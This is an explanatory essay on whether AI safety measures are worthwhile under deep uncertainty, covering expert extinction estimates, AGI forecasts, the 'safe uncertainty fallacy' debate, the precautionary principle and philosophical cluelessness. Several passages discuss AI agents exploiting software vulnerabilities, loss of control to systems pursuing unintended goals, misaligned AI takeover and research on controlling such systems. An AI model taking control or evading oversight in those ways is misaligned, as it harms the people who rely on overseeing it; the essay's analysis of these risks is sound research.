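# Which AI safety actions keep their value whether transformative AI saves or endangers us

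## What is at stake, and how uncertain is it?

Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, defined transformative AI as artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters who need something measurable often look for a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a large share of mental work, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND.

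The definition specifies how large the change is, but not whether it is good or bad. Optimists imagine cured diseases, faster science and material plenty, while pessimists imagine human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, which the literature calls disempowerment. It helps to simplify these possibilities into two worlds, although reality may well mix them. In the favourable world, AI development goes well without extra safety measures, and in the dangerous world, it ends in catastrophe without them.

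The clearest gain of 2026 was in mathematics. In September OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). It is much less clear how far this ability will carry over into medicine. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute puts such questions to computer scientists, economists and technologists every month. In results summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10%.

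AI agents can now find and exploit security holes in real software, according to the computer scientist Dawn Song, who cites two hacking tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym. Song adds that without safeguards this skill could enable cyberattacks at scale. Song's comment accompanies *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models) signed in July. The signatories worry most about the automation of AI research itself, which the leading companies believe they may be close to achieving. They see a real risk that AI capabilities would then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. This loss of control is a projection, unlike the hacking skill, which has been shown in tests. But the people making the projection include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, and they are asking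 for tools that could slow their own companies down.

The two dangers call for different remedies. Hacking depends largely on what people do with a capable system, and it is harder to contain when the system is an open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so nobody can undo its release. Loss of control can happen without a malicious user, if a system pursues something its makers never intended. Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

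### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The most widely used figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One question asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). At least half of them said 5% or less, while a minority gave numbers high enough to pull the mean to more than three times the median. The question's wording seems to matter little. The survey used four versions, and the median was 5% on three of them and 10% on the other, according to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the group behind the survey.

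Who answers matters much more. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. They suspect that people already worried about AI were more likely to attend, but the slight difference in the question and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys may also explain some of the gap.

Prominent individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01%, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%. Several of these are older statements. More estimates followed in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher publicly warned of human extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives three of them. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment,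 put the chance above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Neel Nanda of DeepMind said at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

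Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because they cover different periods and different events, and Williams's depends on what governments do. People who speak up in support of a warning are also not a random sample of the field. In the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a much broader group of over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries answered an open question about what worries them most, and existential threat was not the main answer. That is compatible with a median of 5%, since a person can think extinction possible and still worry more about something likelier. It also doesn't mean that researchers are content with the present pace. In a survey reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half favour slowing or stopping frontier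 development.

### When it might arrive

Most forecasts are about human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), rather than transformative AI. AGI is roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. Sarma and colleagues collected the main forecasts in a review, which is valuable for comparing existing estimates. Language models drafted most of the review, and the RAND team checked it.

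| Who | Milestone | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| AI researchers, median | Full automation of labour | 2164 (asked in 2022) | 2116 (asked in 2023) |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting platform | AGI by the platform's own criteria | about 2070 (in 2020) | about 2033 (in early 2026) |
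| Some leaders of frontier companies | AGI | – | one to four years from early 2026 |

Every forecast that has a previous version now gives an earlier date. The dates themselves are harder to trust than this trend. The same researchers gave dates 69 years apart for two similar-sounding milestones, and Metaculus needs checkable criteria, which set a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do. The 2047 estimate is also three years old, and much has happened since.

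For LEAP, the institute asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the "rapid" AI progress scenario as the closest match to reality. The average answer was 23%. This is a forecast of other people's opinions, but it was widely reported as the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid progress by 2030. The institute corrected its report after a critic pointed out the error, as an update to *Introducing LEAP* explains. Summaries with the old wording, including Wladawsky-Berger's, are still in circulation.

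### What the disagreement rests on

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the first is predicting when a laboratory will have a capable system and the second when AI will affect the economy. But Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In one tournament, specialists and superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured debate.

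Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining uncertainty to three questions, the most basic being whether present methods are enough. One camp points to scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more computing power and data, and sees no reason for them to fail. The other camp, which includes LeCun, holds that language models lack an understanding of the physical world and an ability to plan, and that more scale will not supply them. High-quality human text may also run out between 2026 and 2032. The review proposes testing whether the gains carry over to genuinely new problems. Open problems in mathematics are a fair test because they have no known answers to memorise, and the results of autumn 2026 favour the first camp. Those results are weaker evidence about work in the physical world.

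It is also uncertain how quickly capable AI will spread. Productivity gains in American factories trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades, and regulation, liability and the need to build physical infrastructure could slow AI in the same way. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. Those who expect rapid change add that a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike electricity, could help remove the obstacles to its own adoption.

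The risk of catastrophe depends most on what happens once AI does most AI research. If progress stays gradual, each advance has visible effects before the next one comes, and people have years to react. If a feedback loop produces years of progress in months, all of that progress could happen inside a company before outsiders notice. Limited hardware, limited data or diminishing returns could also hold progress back for a decade or more. Evidence of how much research AI already does would help show which of these is most likely, but AI companies hold most of it.

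*The AI Risk Spectrum* names two more factors that estimates of catastrophe depend on: how hard alignment turns out to be and how institutions respond. The second is easy to overlook. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% may be assuming that companies and governments will take precautions. If so, the estimate isn't evidence that precautions are unnecessary.

### How recent forecasts have fared

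Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most people had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, and AI experts did so by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18.

Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of Millennium Prize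 stature, which was nearly three decades too late. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

One exception is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI reaches superintelligence within about three years. It overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on their quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. So far, then, forecasters have underestimated what AI can do and what its makers earn, but not its effect on the wider economy, which is the effect that defines transformative AI.

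Forecasters have therefore mostly underestimated the pace of progress, which is a reason to expect transformative AI sooner. This alone is no reason to expect a better or worse outcome, because faster progress brings both the cures and the hazards sooner. Concluding that speed adds danger requires a further premise, such as that safety work takes a certain number of years however fast capabilities grow. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* believe something similar, but the forecasting record cannot show whether they are right.

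### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 5% chance of losing 1,000 lives therefore counts the same as the certain loss of 50.

The difficulty in this case is choosing which probability to use. If the estimates above are treated as chances of extinction, then with a world population of about eight billion, LeCun's figure gives an expected loss of fewer than 800,000 lives, the survey median gives 400 million, and Irving's figure gives four billion. The highest result is at least 5,000 times the lowest.

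In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, as at a roulette table, from what is now called Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the possible outcomes but have no basis for assigning odds to them. John Maynard Keynes, writing in 1937, gave as examples of such uncertainty the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. People disagree about whether AI is another example. Many experts do state odds, and some philosophers think a rational person always can. But no one has a track record of predicting the arrival of AGI, let alone extinction, so there is nothing to check those odds against.

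Deep uncertainty is the condition in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes. AI meets all three criteria. Estimated probabilities run from near zero to near one. Causal models differ on scaling, diffusion and what follows the automation of research. Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still act differently, because they weigh security against innovation differently. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that foreign policy specialists disagreed on almost everything about AI in 2035, except that governments are failing to keep up.

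Analysts developed robust decision making for conditions like these, as a way to compare plans without agreed probabilities. Others draw a simpler conclusion, known as the symmetric uncertainty argument. They argue that no action is better supported than carrying on as before, because for all anyone knows AI is as likely to help as to harm.

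## Does not knowing which way AI will go justify doing nothing?

People rarely write out the symmetric uncertainty argument in full. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Nobody can foresee whether transformative AI will do more good or more harm.
2. So, for all anyone knows, a good outcome is as likely as a bad one.
3. So any measure meant to make AI safer is as likely to make things worse as to make them better.
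4. People should depart from the default course only if they have better reason to expect improvement than damage.
5. So carrying on, with development at its present pace and no added safety measures, is justified.

The weak step in the argument for doing nothing is the move from uncertainty about outcomes to uncertainty about which measures are worthwhile. Someone can have no idea how AI will turn out and still have good reason to think a particular precaution is worth taking. But most of the published debate has been about whether anyone can foresee anything useful at all.

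### Cowen's case for agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen makes the best-known case against foresight in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He argues that nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels had any real idea of the changes ahead, and that nobody does any better with AI today. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is fairly unlikely.

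Cowen's best point is that the longer people reason about the future from a blank slate, the more pessimistic they become, whether or not AI is dangerous. This happens because a story in which AI goes well has to explain how the economy, politics and daily life would fit together in a world nobody has seen, while a story in which everyone dies needs only one thing to go wrong. Cowen also distrusts long arguments, and simple arithmetic supports him. If an argument has nine steps, and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all nine hold is only 39%.

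Cowen also points to the printing press, which helped bring on religious wars and later spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, but he thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. Some people object that they would not board a plane with unknown odds of landing. Cowen replies that staying on the ground is not an option because the stable world of recent decades is ending anyway. He argues that a country that waits may get the upheaval without the benefits, or let China take the lead.

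The appeal to history is hard to reconcile with the agnosticism, because if nobody can foresee what a radical technology will do, the success of the printing press cannot show that AI will succeed too. The historical record is also biased, since nobody would survive to record a technology that killed everyone. The point about storytelling is stronger, but it counts only against pessimism based on stories, not against pessimism based on tests in which AI systems found and exploited security holes.

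Cowen opposes halting or slowing AI, but he does not conclude that people should do nothing. He supports alignment work and has funded some of it. Basharzad (2026) goes further in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, a response to the open letter "We Must Act Now", which Cowen signed.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi makes a newer version of the argument. Hattiangadi argues that nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build a machine smarter than people, so the prediction that machines will soon do it is pure speculation. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that this proves too much, because one could say the same of any invention the day before someone made it.

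### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to infer "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He objected to Cowen's reasoning, and said he would stand by that objection even if AI never did anything wrong. He could not find a strong version of Cowen's argument, and he rejected all three readings he considered.

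Uncertainty about AI does not by itself favor a low estimate of extinction risk over a high one. One argument for a low estimate is that things that kill all of humanity are very rare, and nobody has strong enough evidence to move away from that base rate. Alexander asks the reader to imagine a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and that would not be reassuring. The choice of base rate is also open to dispute. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by Alexander's count, evolution has produced a more intelligent successor to an existing human-like species about a dozen times, and the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk near 100%.

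Counting the ways AI could go gives the chance of extinction only if the scenarios are equally specific and equally likely, and nobody has shown that they are. So even if extinction is one of a hundred scenarios, its chance isn't necessarily 1%. If aliens were coming to Earth, anyone could lower the estimated danger as far as they liked by inventing more harmless motives for the visit, such as research, missionary work or trade for uranium.

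Alexander also considers the rule that a claim without proof has a probability of zero. His counterexample comes from early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had studied the question, so there was also no evidence that it didn't.

Alexander concludes that someone totally ignorant about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone who gives a different number must argue for it. This conflicts with his own objection to counting scenarios. Catastrophe gets 50% if the options are "catastrophe or no catastrophe", but 33% if they are "catastrophe, mild disappointment or great success", and ignorance does not determine which list to use. His three readings also leave out Cowen's claims that storytelling favours pessimism and that stability is not an option. The reply does establish that a low estimate of the danger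 needs support just as a high one does.

Both men have since become more specific. According to *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), Cowen forecast in a keynote that AI would raise economic growth only from about 2% to about 2.5% because of human bottlenecks. That is far less than the tenfold acceleration that forecasters associate with transformative AI. If economists may make predictions this definite about a radical technology, people who predict harm may make them too.

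In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) notes that Cowen has also been challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias answers that safety advocates have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as "buy Nvidia". A week later, in *Wednesday assorted links*, Cowen (2026) linked to a post arguing that if people expected either ruin or a boom, interest rates would soar, because nobody would lend at 5%. Calm bond markets may well show that investors think both extremes unlikely, but a radical agnostic denies that anyone can estimate those odds.

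Alexander has become less pessimistic. In *My AI Opinions* (2026) he gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate humanity.

### Do new technologies go well or badly by default?

Someone who accepts Cowen's warning and puts less trust in detailed predictions about AI should expect more or less danger than before, depending on what they would expect without those predictions.

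*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* distinguishes default-success situations from default-failure ones. In a default-success situation, accidents are rare and usually require several independent failures at once. Modern aviation is an example, after decades of engineering and checklists. In a default-failure situation, things go wrong unless someone gets them right. A new computer program, for example, usually crashes the first time it runs, and fixing one bug reveals the next. Default failure is typical of first attempts, such as test launches of rockets, and of systems that a competent adversary is trying to break. The essay argues that AGI falls into both of these categories.

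Suppose a person's detailed reasoning gives a 30% chance of catastrophe, but they give that reasoning only half the weight in their final estimate. If their fallback is that new technologies nearly always work out, with, say, a 1% chance of catastrophe, the combined estimate drops to about 16%. If their fallback is that superhuman AI goes wrong 80% of the time, the combined estimate rises to 55%.

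In the essay's example, Alice gives a high probability of doom, and Bob calls her overconfident because people are bad at predicting the future. According to the essay, the two may be equally uncertain but start from different defaults. Similarly, an engineer who thinks a company's software is insecure would not be reassured to hear that they don't fully understand it. Bob would do better to give concrete reasons for hope, such as a plausible way to delay AGI while researchers solve alignment. Uncertainty can still lower a very high estimate, according to the essay. Someone whose model of the future gives 99% might lower their estimate to 90% because governments could act or research could go better than expected.

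Readers of the essay objected that nobody can conclude that failure is the default without a model of what advanced AI will be like, which is exactly what sceptics doubt. One compared the situation to worrying about a bomb made from a hypothetical chemical, where the main uncertainty is whether anyone can make the chemical rather than whether someone can defuse the bomb. The author agreed that the essay alone should not persuade a sceptic that the risk is high. Even if failure is the default, that is a reason to fear extinction only if some early failure cannot be repaired. Most programs that crash do no lasting harm, because the programmer fixes them and runs them again.

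The same disagreement underlies Alexander's recent exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has doubted doomsday scenarios in print since 2018 and did so again in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agrees that progress will eventually level off, but he sees no compelling argument that it will do so at any particular point, including just short of human ability. Bob owes Alice a concrete reason for hope, such as Pinker's claim about observation and experiment, and not knowing where progress will stop doesn't count as one.

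### Uncertain outcomes and useful actions

Settling the default would help in estimating the danger, but the symmetric uncertainty argument fails even at exactly even odds. It treats three different claims as one:

- **Outcomes:** AI is equally likely to turn out well or badly.
- **Actions:** a given safety measure is equally likely to help or to harm.
- **Evidence:** the evidence that AI is dangerous and the evidence that it is safe are equally strong.

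Only the claim about actions bears directly on what to do, and it doesn't follow from the claim about outcomes. Suppose, as a simplified example, that carrying on is worth +100 in the favourable world and −100 in the dangerous one. Halting prevents both the benefits and the harm, so it is worth 0 in either world. A third option is to run a test that reveals which world this is, and then halt only if it is the dangerous one. The test reduces the value of either result by 5.

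| Action | Favourable world | Dangerous world | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, then halt only in the dangerous world | +95 | −5 | +45 |

Carrying on and halting both average 0, as expected from the symmetric uncertainty argument. Testing averages 45, even though nobody knows beforehand which world we are in, because the result lets us act differently in each. Doctors use the same logic when they biopsy a lump that could be benign or malignant. The expected gain from learning before deciding, which economists call the value of information, is 50 here before subtracting the cost of the test.

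With these payoffs, testing beats both carrying on and halting whenever the chance of the dangerous world is between 5% and 95%, so the case for testing doesn't depend on even odds. If catastrophe counts as −1,000 instead of −100, the threshold above which testing beats carrying on falls to 0.5%.

The test does have to be informative. Suppose it gives the right answer only some of the time, and people halt or carry on according to the result. At even odds, the test is worth having only if it is right more than 55% of the time. A test no better than a coin toss would average −5, because people would spend resources on it and learn nothing. In this example, the measure would be as likely to help as to harm only if the test were useless, and nobody can infer whether it is useless from the odds of the two worlds.

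Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both give heads a 50% chance. More tosses would teach the first person almost nothing, but the second could learn a lot from a few dozen. If the evidence about AI is balanced because there is little of it, that is a reason to gather more.

AI researchers seem to separate what will happen from what to do in this way. Katja Grace and colleagues repeated their survey in 2024 with 1,580 researchers, and Alexander (2026) reports the results in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Just over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more, but 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. So at least some of those who put the chance below 10% wanted this too.

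In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander's 20% figure assumes that companies keep working on safety as much as they do now. If they did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage, his figure would be 50%. Both numbers are personal guesses, but the difference between them is his estimate of how much safety work reduces the danger. Someone who rejects the 20% could still accept that the work helps.

Claims about what would happen if people took a certain step are harder to check than ordinary predictions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how well they do on conditional questions, such as how a given election result would affect the stock market. Cowen's doubts about prediction therefore apply more strongly to confident claims about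 particular policies than to forecasting in general.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* distinguishes two reasons people might dismiss AI risk. They may be confident that the risk is negligible, which requires evidence about AI, or they may think that people should ignore the risk even though it isn't negligible, which requires a theory of decision-making on which large risks don't count. Saying that nobody knows which way AI will go provides neither the evidence nor the theory.

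### Carrying on is also a choice

The symmetric uncertainty argument also assumes that people should carry on as they are unless they have a reason to change course. But carrying on is an action with consequences. Companies build data centres, train new models and release them, some as open-weight models that nobody can recall. Cowen himself remarks that no option preserves the old stability, which counts against treating any course as the default.

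The argument also works in reverse. Suppose governments had halted frontier AI last year and were now discussing whether to restart it. Someone could argue that the halt should stay because nobody knows whether restarting would help or harm. This uses the same premises to reach the opposite conclusion. Since the argument supports whatever people are already doing, it gives them no reason to keep doing it.

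There may be other reasons to put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, says that people worried about AI are too ready to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. We can weigh the value of freedom and the dangers of state power against the danger from AI. Cowen's objection applies much more strongly to a compulsory halt than to research or voluntary testing.

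Halting AI development is no more neutral than continuing it. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that a pause would frighten off investors and could end AI progress for good, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, because people would not forget about something so valuable. Alexander favours a pause of about five years, but estimates that during a 30-year pause, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and social decline would each carry about a 5% chance of humanity destroying itself. According to *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), he also disagrees that AI companies should stop unilaterally. One can therefore reject the safe uncertainty fallacy without wanting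 development to stop regardless of the consequences.

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) made the matching objection to people who treat uncertainty as a reason to forbid things. He examined the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires regulation whenever an activity may threaten health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) states that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". This reverses the symmetric uncertainty argument by treating ignorance as a reason to stop.

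Sunstein objects that the strong principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because every option carries risks. Long trials protect patients from unsafe drugs but also keep good drugs from people who are dying. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. A stricter limit on arsenic in American drinking water would have cost over $200 million and saved from six to a hundred or more lives a year. But expensive rules make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. On the most pessimistic estimate of that effect, the spending could have caused as many as 30 deaths a year. Sunstein does not endorse this figure, but uses it to show that if a speculative harm is enough to forbid something, it is enough to forbid the regulation too.

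He thinks people overlook this because they see only some of the effects. Losses from a new activity are more vivid than benefits that never arrive, and people tend to regard nature as safe and human intervention as dangerous. A strict precautionary rule would prohibit developing AI because it might end in extinction, and would also prohibit halting it because we might lose cures that AI could have found.

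Sunstein does not object to the weak form of the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of certainty does not justify refusing to act. The Rio Declaration of 1992 applies it to "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein wants regulators to pay careful attention to unlikely catastrophes and weigh the risks on all sides according to the facts. To do that, they need at least a rough idea of what each measure would do. Some philosophers doubt that people have even a rough idea, and call this condition cluelessness.

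## What if nobody can tell whether an action helps or harms?

Cluelessness means having no justified view on whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than the alternative's. A doctor can often tell whether a medicine helped a patient, but not whether the world will be better in a thousand years because the patient lived. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that only an action's consequences make it right or wrong. Part of the difficulty is that even small actions change who will be born. If someone helps a stranger across the road, a driver may get home a minute later and conceive a different child. That child's descendants could affect the world for centuries in ways that could easily outweigh the good done to the stranger.

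Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that cases like this are less worrying than they look. Helping the stranger could lead to the birth of a tyrant, but as far as anyone can tell, walking past is just as likely to. The unforeseeable effects therefore cancel out in expectation, and the choice can rest on the stranger's safety. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. She contrasts it with complex cluelessness, in which people have real reasons to expect both good and bad effects but don't know how to weigh those reasons against each other.

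If the unforeseeable effects of an AI safety measure are truly symmetric, they cancel out, and the choice depends on the foreseeable effects. Someone who expects a test to reveal a dangerous flaw should then run it. True symmetry therefore supports acting, contrary to the symmetric uncertainty argument. Complex cluelessness supports neither acting nor carrying on as before, because both have far-reaching effects that nobody can weigh.

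AI safety measures look more like the complex case. Research on controlling AI systems might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make companies complacent and lead them to release systems they would otherwise have held back. These are specific reasons for hope and worry, and we have no obvious basis for assuming they cancel out.

### When a probability is a range

Calculating an ordinary expected value requires a single probability for each outcome. Many philosophers think any single number would be arbitrary in cases of complex cluelessness, so they represent a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities instead, known as imprecise probabilities.

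Suppose a safety measure will do either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm compared with carrying on without it, and the evidence only narrows its chance of helping to between 40% and 60%. Its expected value is −20 at the bottom of that range and +20 at the top. Under the usual rule, called maximality, one option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. So the measure is neither better nor worse than carrying on without it, and either choice is permissible.

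This is different from a tie. Someone who put the chance at exactly 50% would value the measure at 0, so any small extra benefit would make it worth taking. But when the expected value ranges from −20 to +20, adding a sure benefit of 5 shifts the range to −15 to +25, which still includes zero. Only a sure benefit of more than 20 would settle the question. Similarly, for many people choosing between two very different careers, an extra $5 a year in one of the salaries doesn't decide the matter.

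*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) works through a charity example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. A donor can pay for mosquito nets that save a child from malaria, which is worth 10 to that child, or for a treat for a critically ill child, which is worth 1. But saving lives also affects population growth, which could speed up technological progress or exhaust natural resources. Future people lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. If the donor pays for the treat, the chance of depletion is 30%, and the donation is worth 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. If the donor pays for the nets, the chance could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, so their value lies between −60 and 15. The nets are the better choice only if that chance is below 36%.

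The numbers are invented, but they show how uncertain indirect effects can outweigh a tenfold advantage in direct ones. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen (2021) argues from cases like this that many of their priorities conflict with reasonable assumptions about how to act under uncertainty.

### The futures nobody has thought of

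DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that some futures have not occurred to anyone and that people can describe the others only vaguely. For example, "a misaligned superintelligence takes over" could mean that it turns all reachable space into paperclips, or that it leaves humanity 1% of that space. DiGiovanni sees no good reason to weight these two versions 80 to 20 rather than 20 to 80. He also doubts that the considerations people know about are a fair sample of all considerations. People who want to act tend to think of reasons for acting, and everyone notices what their friends and favourite authors discuss.

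His main example is work on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious damage even if they are misaligned. He estimates that a given project could change the chance of a permanent AI takeover by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points, and the chance that relatively benevolent humans shape the long-term future by anything from −0.5 to +1 points. Whether the project is good or bad depends on where in these ranges the true values fall. He says he pulled the numbers "out of thin air", but argues that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges.

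DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways in which such a project could fail to be robust. It lacks outcome robustness if it is uncertain whether its goal would be an improvement. For example, it is unclear to him whether human colonisation of space would be better than colonisation by misaligned AI, once one counts possible effects on alien civilisations. The project lacks implementation robustness if it might not achieve its goal, or might have side effects that outweigh the benefit. Control research might increase the chance of takeover by making companies complacent, or it might prevent a takeover but somehow make a great-power war with new weapons more likely.

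*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) argues from three premises that impartial altruism, which counts everyone's welfare equally wherever and whenever they live, favours no action over any other. First, to prefer one action to another for the good of everyone affected, people must in some sense expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would prefer it too. Second, they cannot expect this if their grasp of the consequences is too coarse. Third, their grasp is too coarse whichever two actions they compare.

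Some philosophers who accept imprecise probabilities reject the last premise. Greaves and William MacAskill wrote in 2021 that every belief in a reasonable range implies that work against AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni replies that this underestimates how easily such work could backfire. Neither side has a track record to cite, because nobody has observed the work's long-term effects.

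### Six ways out, and why DiGiovanni rejects them

The simplest response is to treat unknown considerations as symmetric, meaning they are as likely to favor an action as to count against it. DiGiovanni objects that the symmetry breaks as soon as someone discovers a new consideration. For example, a supporter of campaigns for the welfare of digital minds might learn that the campaigns could make an AI takeover easier by winning sympathy for misaligned systems. The supporter must then decide whether to expect the remaining unknown considerations to be worse as well, and by how much. There are arguments for more pessimism and for less, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they balanced exactly.

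People could instead extrapolate from the considerations they know, as pollsters do from a sample of voters. A pollster can correct for a known bias in the sample, but nobody knows the size or direction of the bias in these considerations. DiGiovanni thinks it is arbitrary to assume that this bias averages out to zero.

Past success seems to be more promising evidence. The writer Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who could not have foreseen the modern world but might have guessed correctly that peace, wisdom and cooperative institutions would improve it. DiGiovanni considers this only weak evidence, because familiar economic and biological forces still governed human welfare over those two centuries and might not do so in a future where superintelligences settle other planets. Even the historical success looks doubtful if animals count, since a stable and prosperous civilisation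 also built factory farms.

Simple heuristics avoid the long chains of reasoning that Cowen distrusts. DiGiovanni agrees that any one complicated effect is less likely than a simple one. But an action may have a huge number of complicated effects, most of them unknown, and together they could matter more than the simple effect that motivated the action.

He considers a focus on lock-in among the strongest of the six. If AI could soon fix the course of the future permanently, people would have to predict only the next few decades to affect everything afterwards. But to rule out doing harm, they would also need a fairly exact idea of how good or bad each possible future is. Suppose a project shifts ten percentage points of probability from an AI takeover to a future under benevolent humans, and one point from a takeover to a future under malevolent humans. The project does harm on balance if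 replacing a takeover with the malevolent future loses more than ten times as much value as replacing it with the benevolent future gains.

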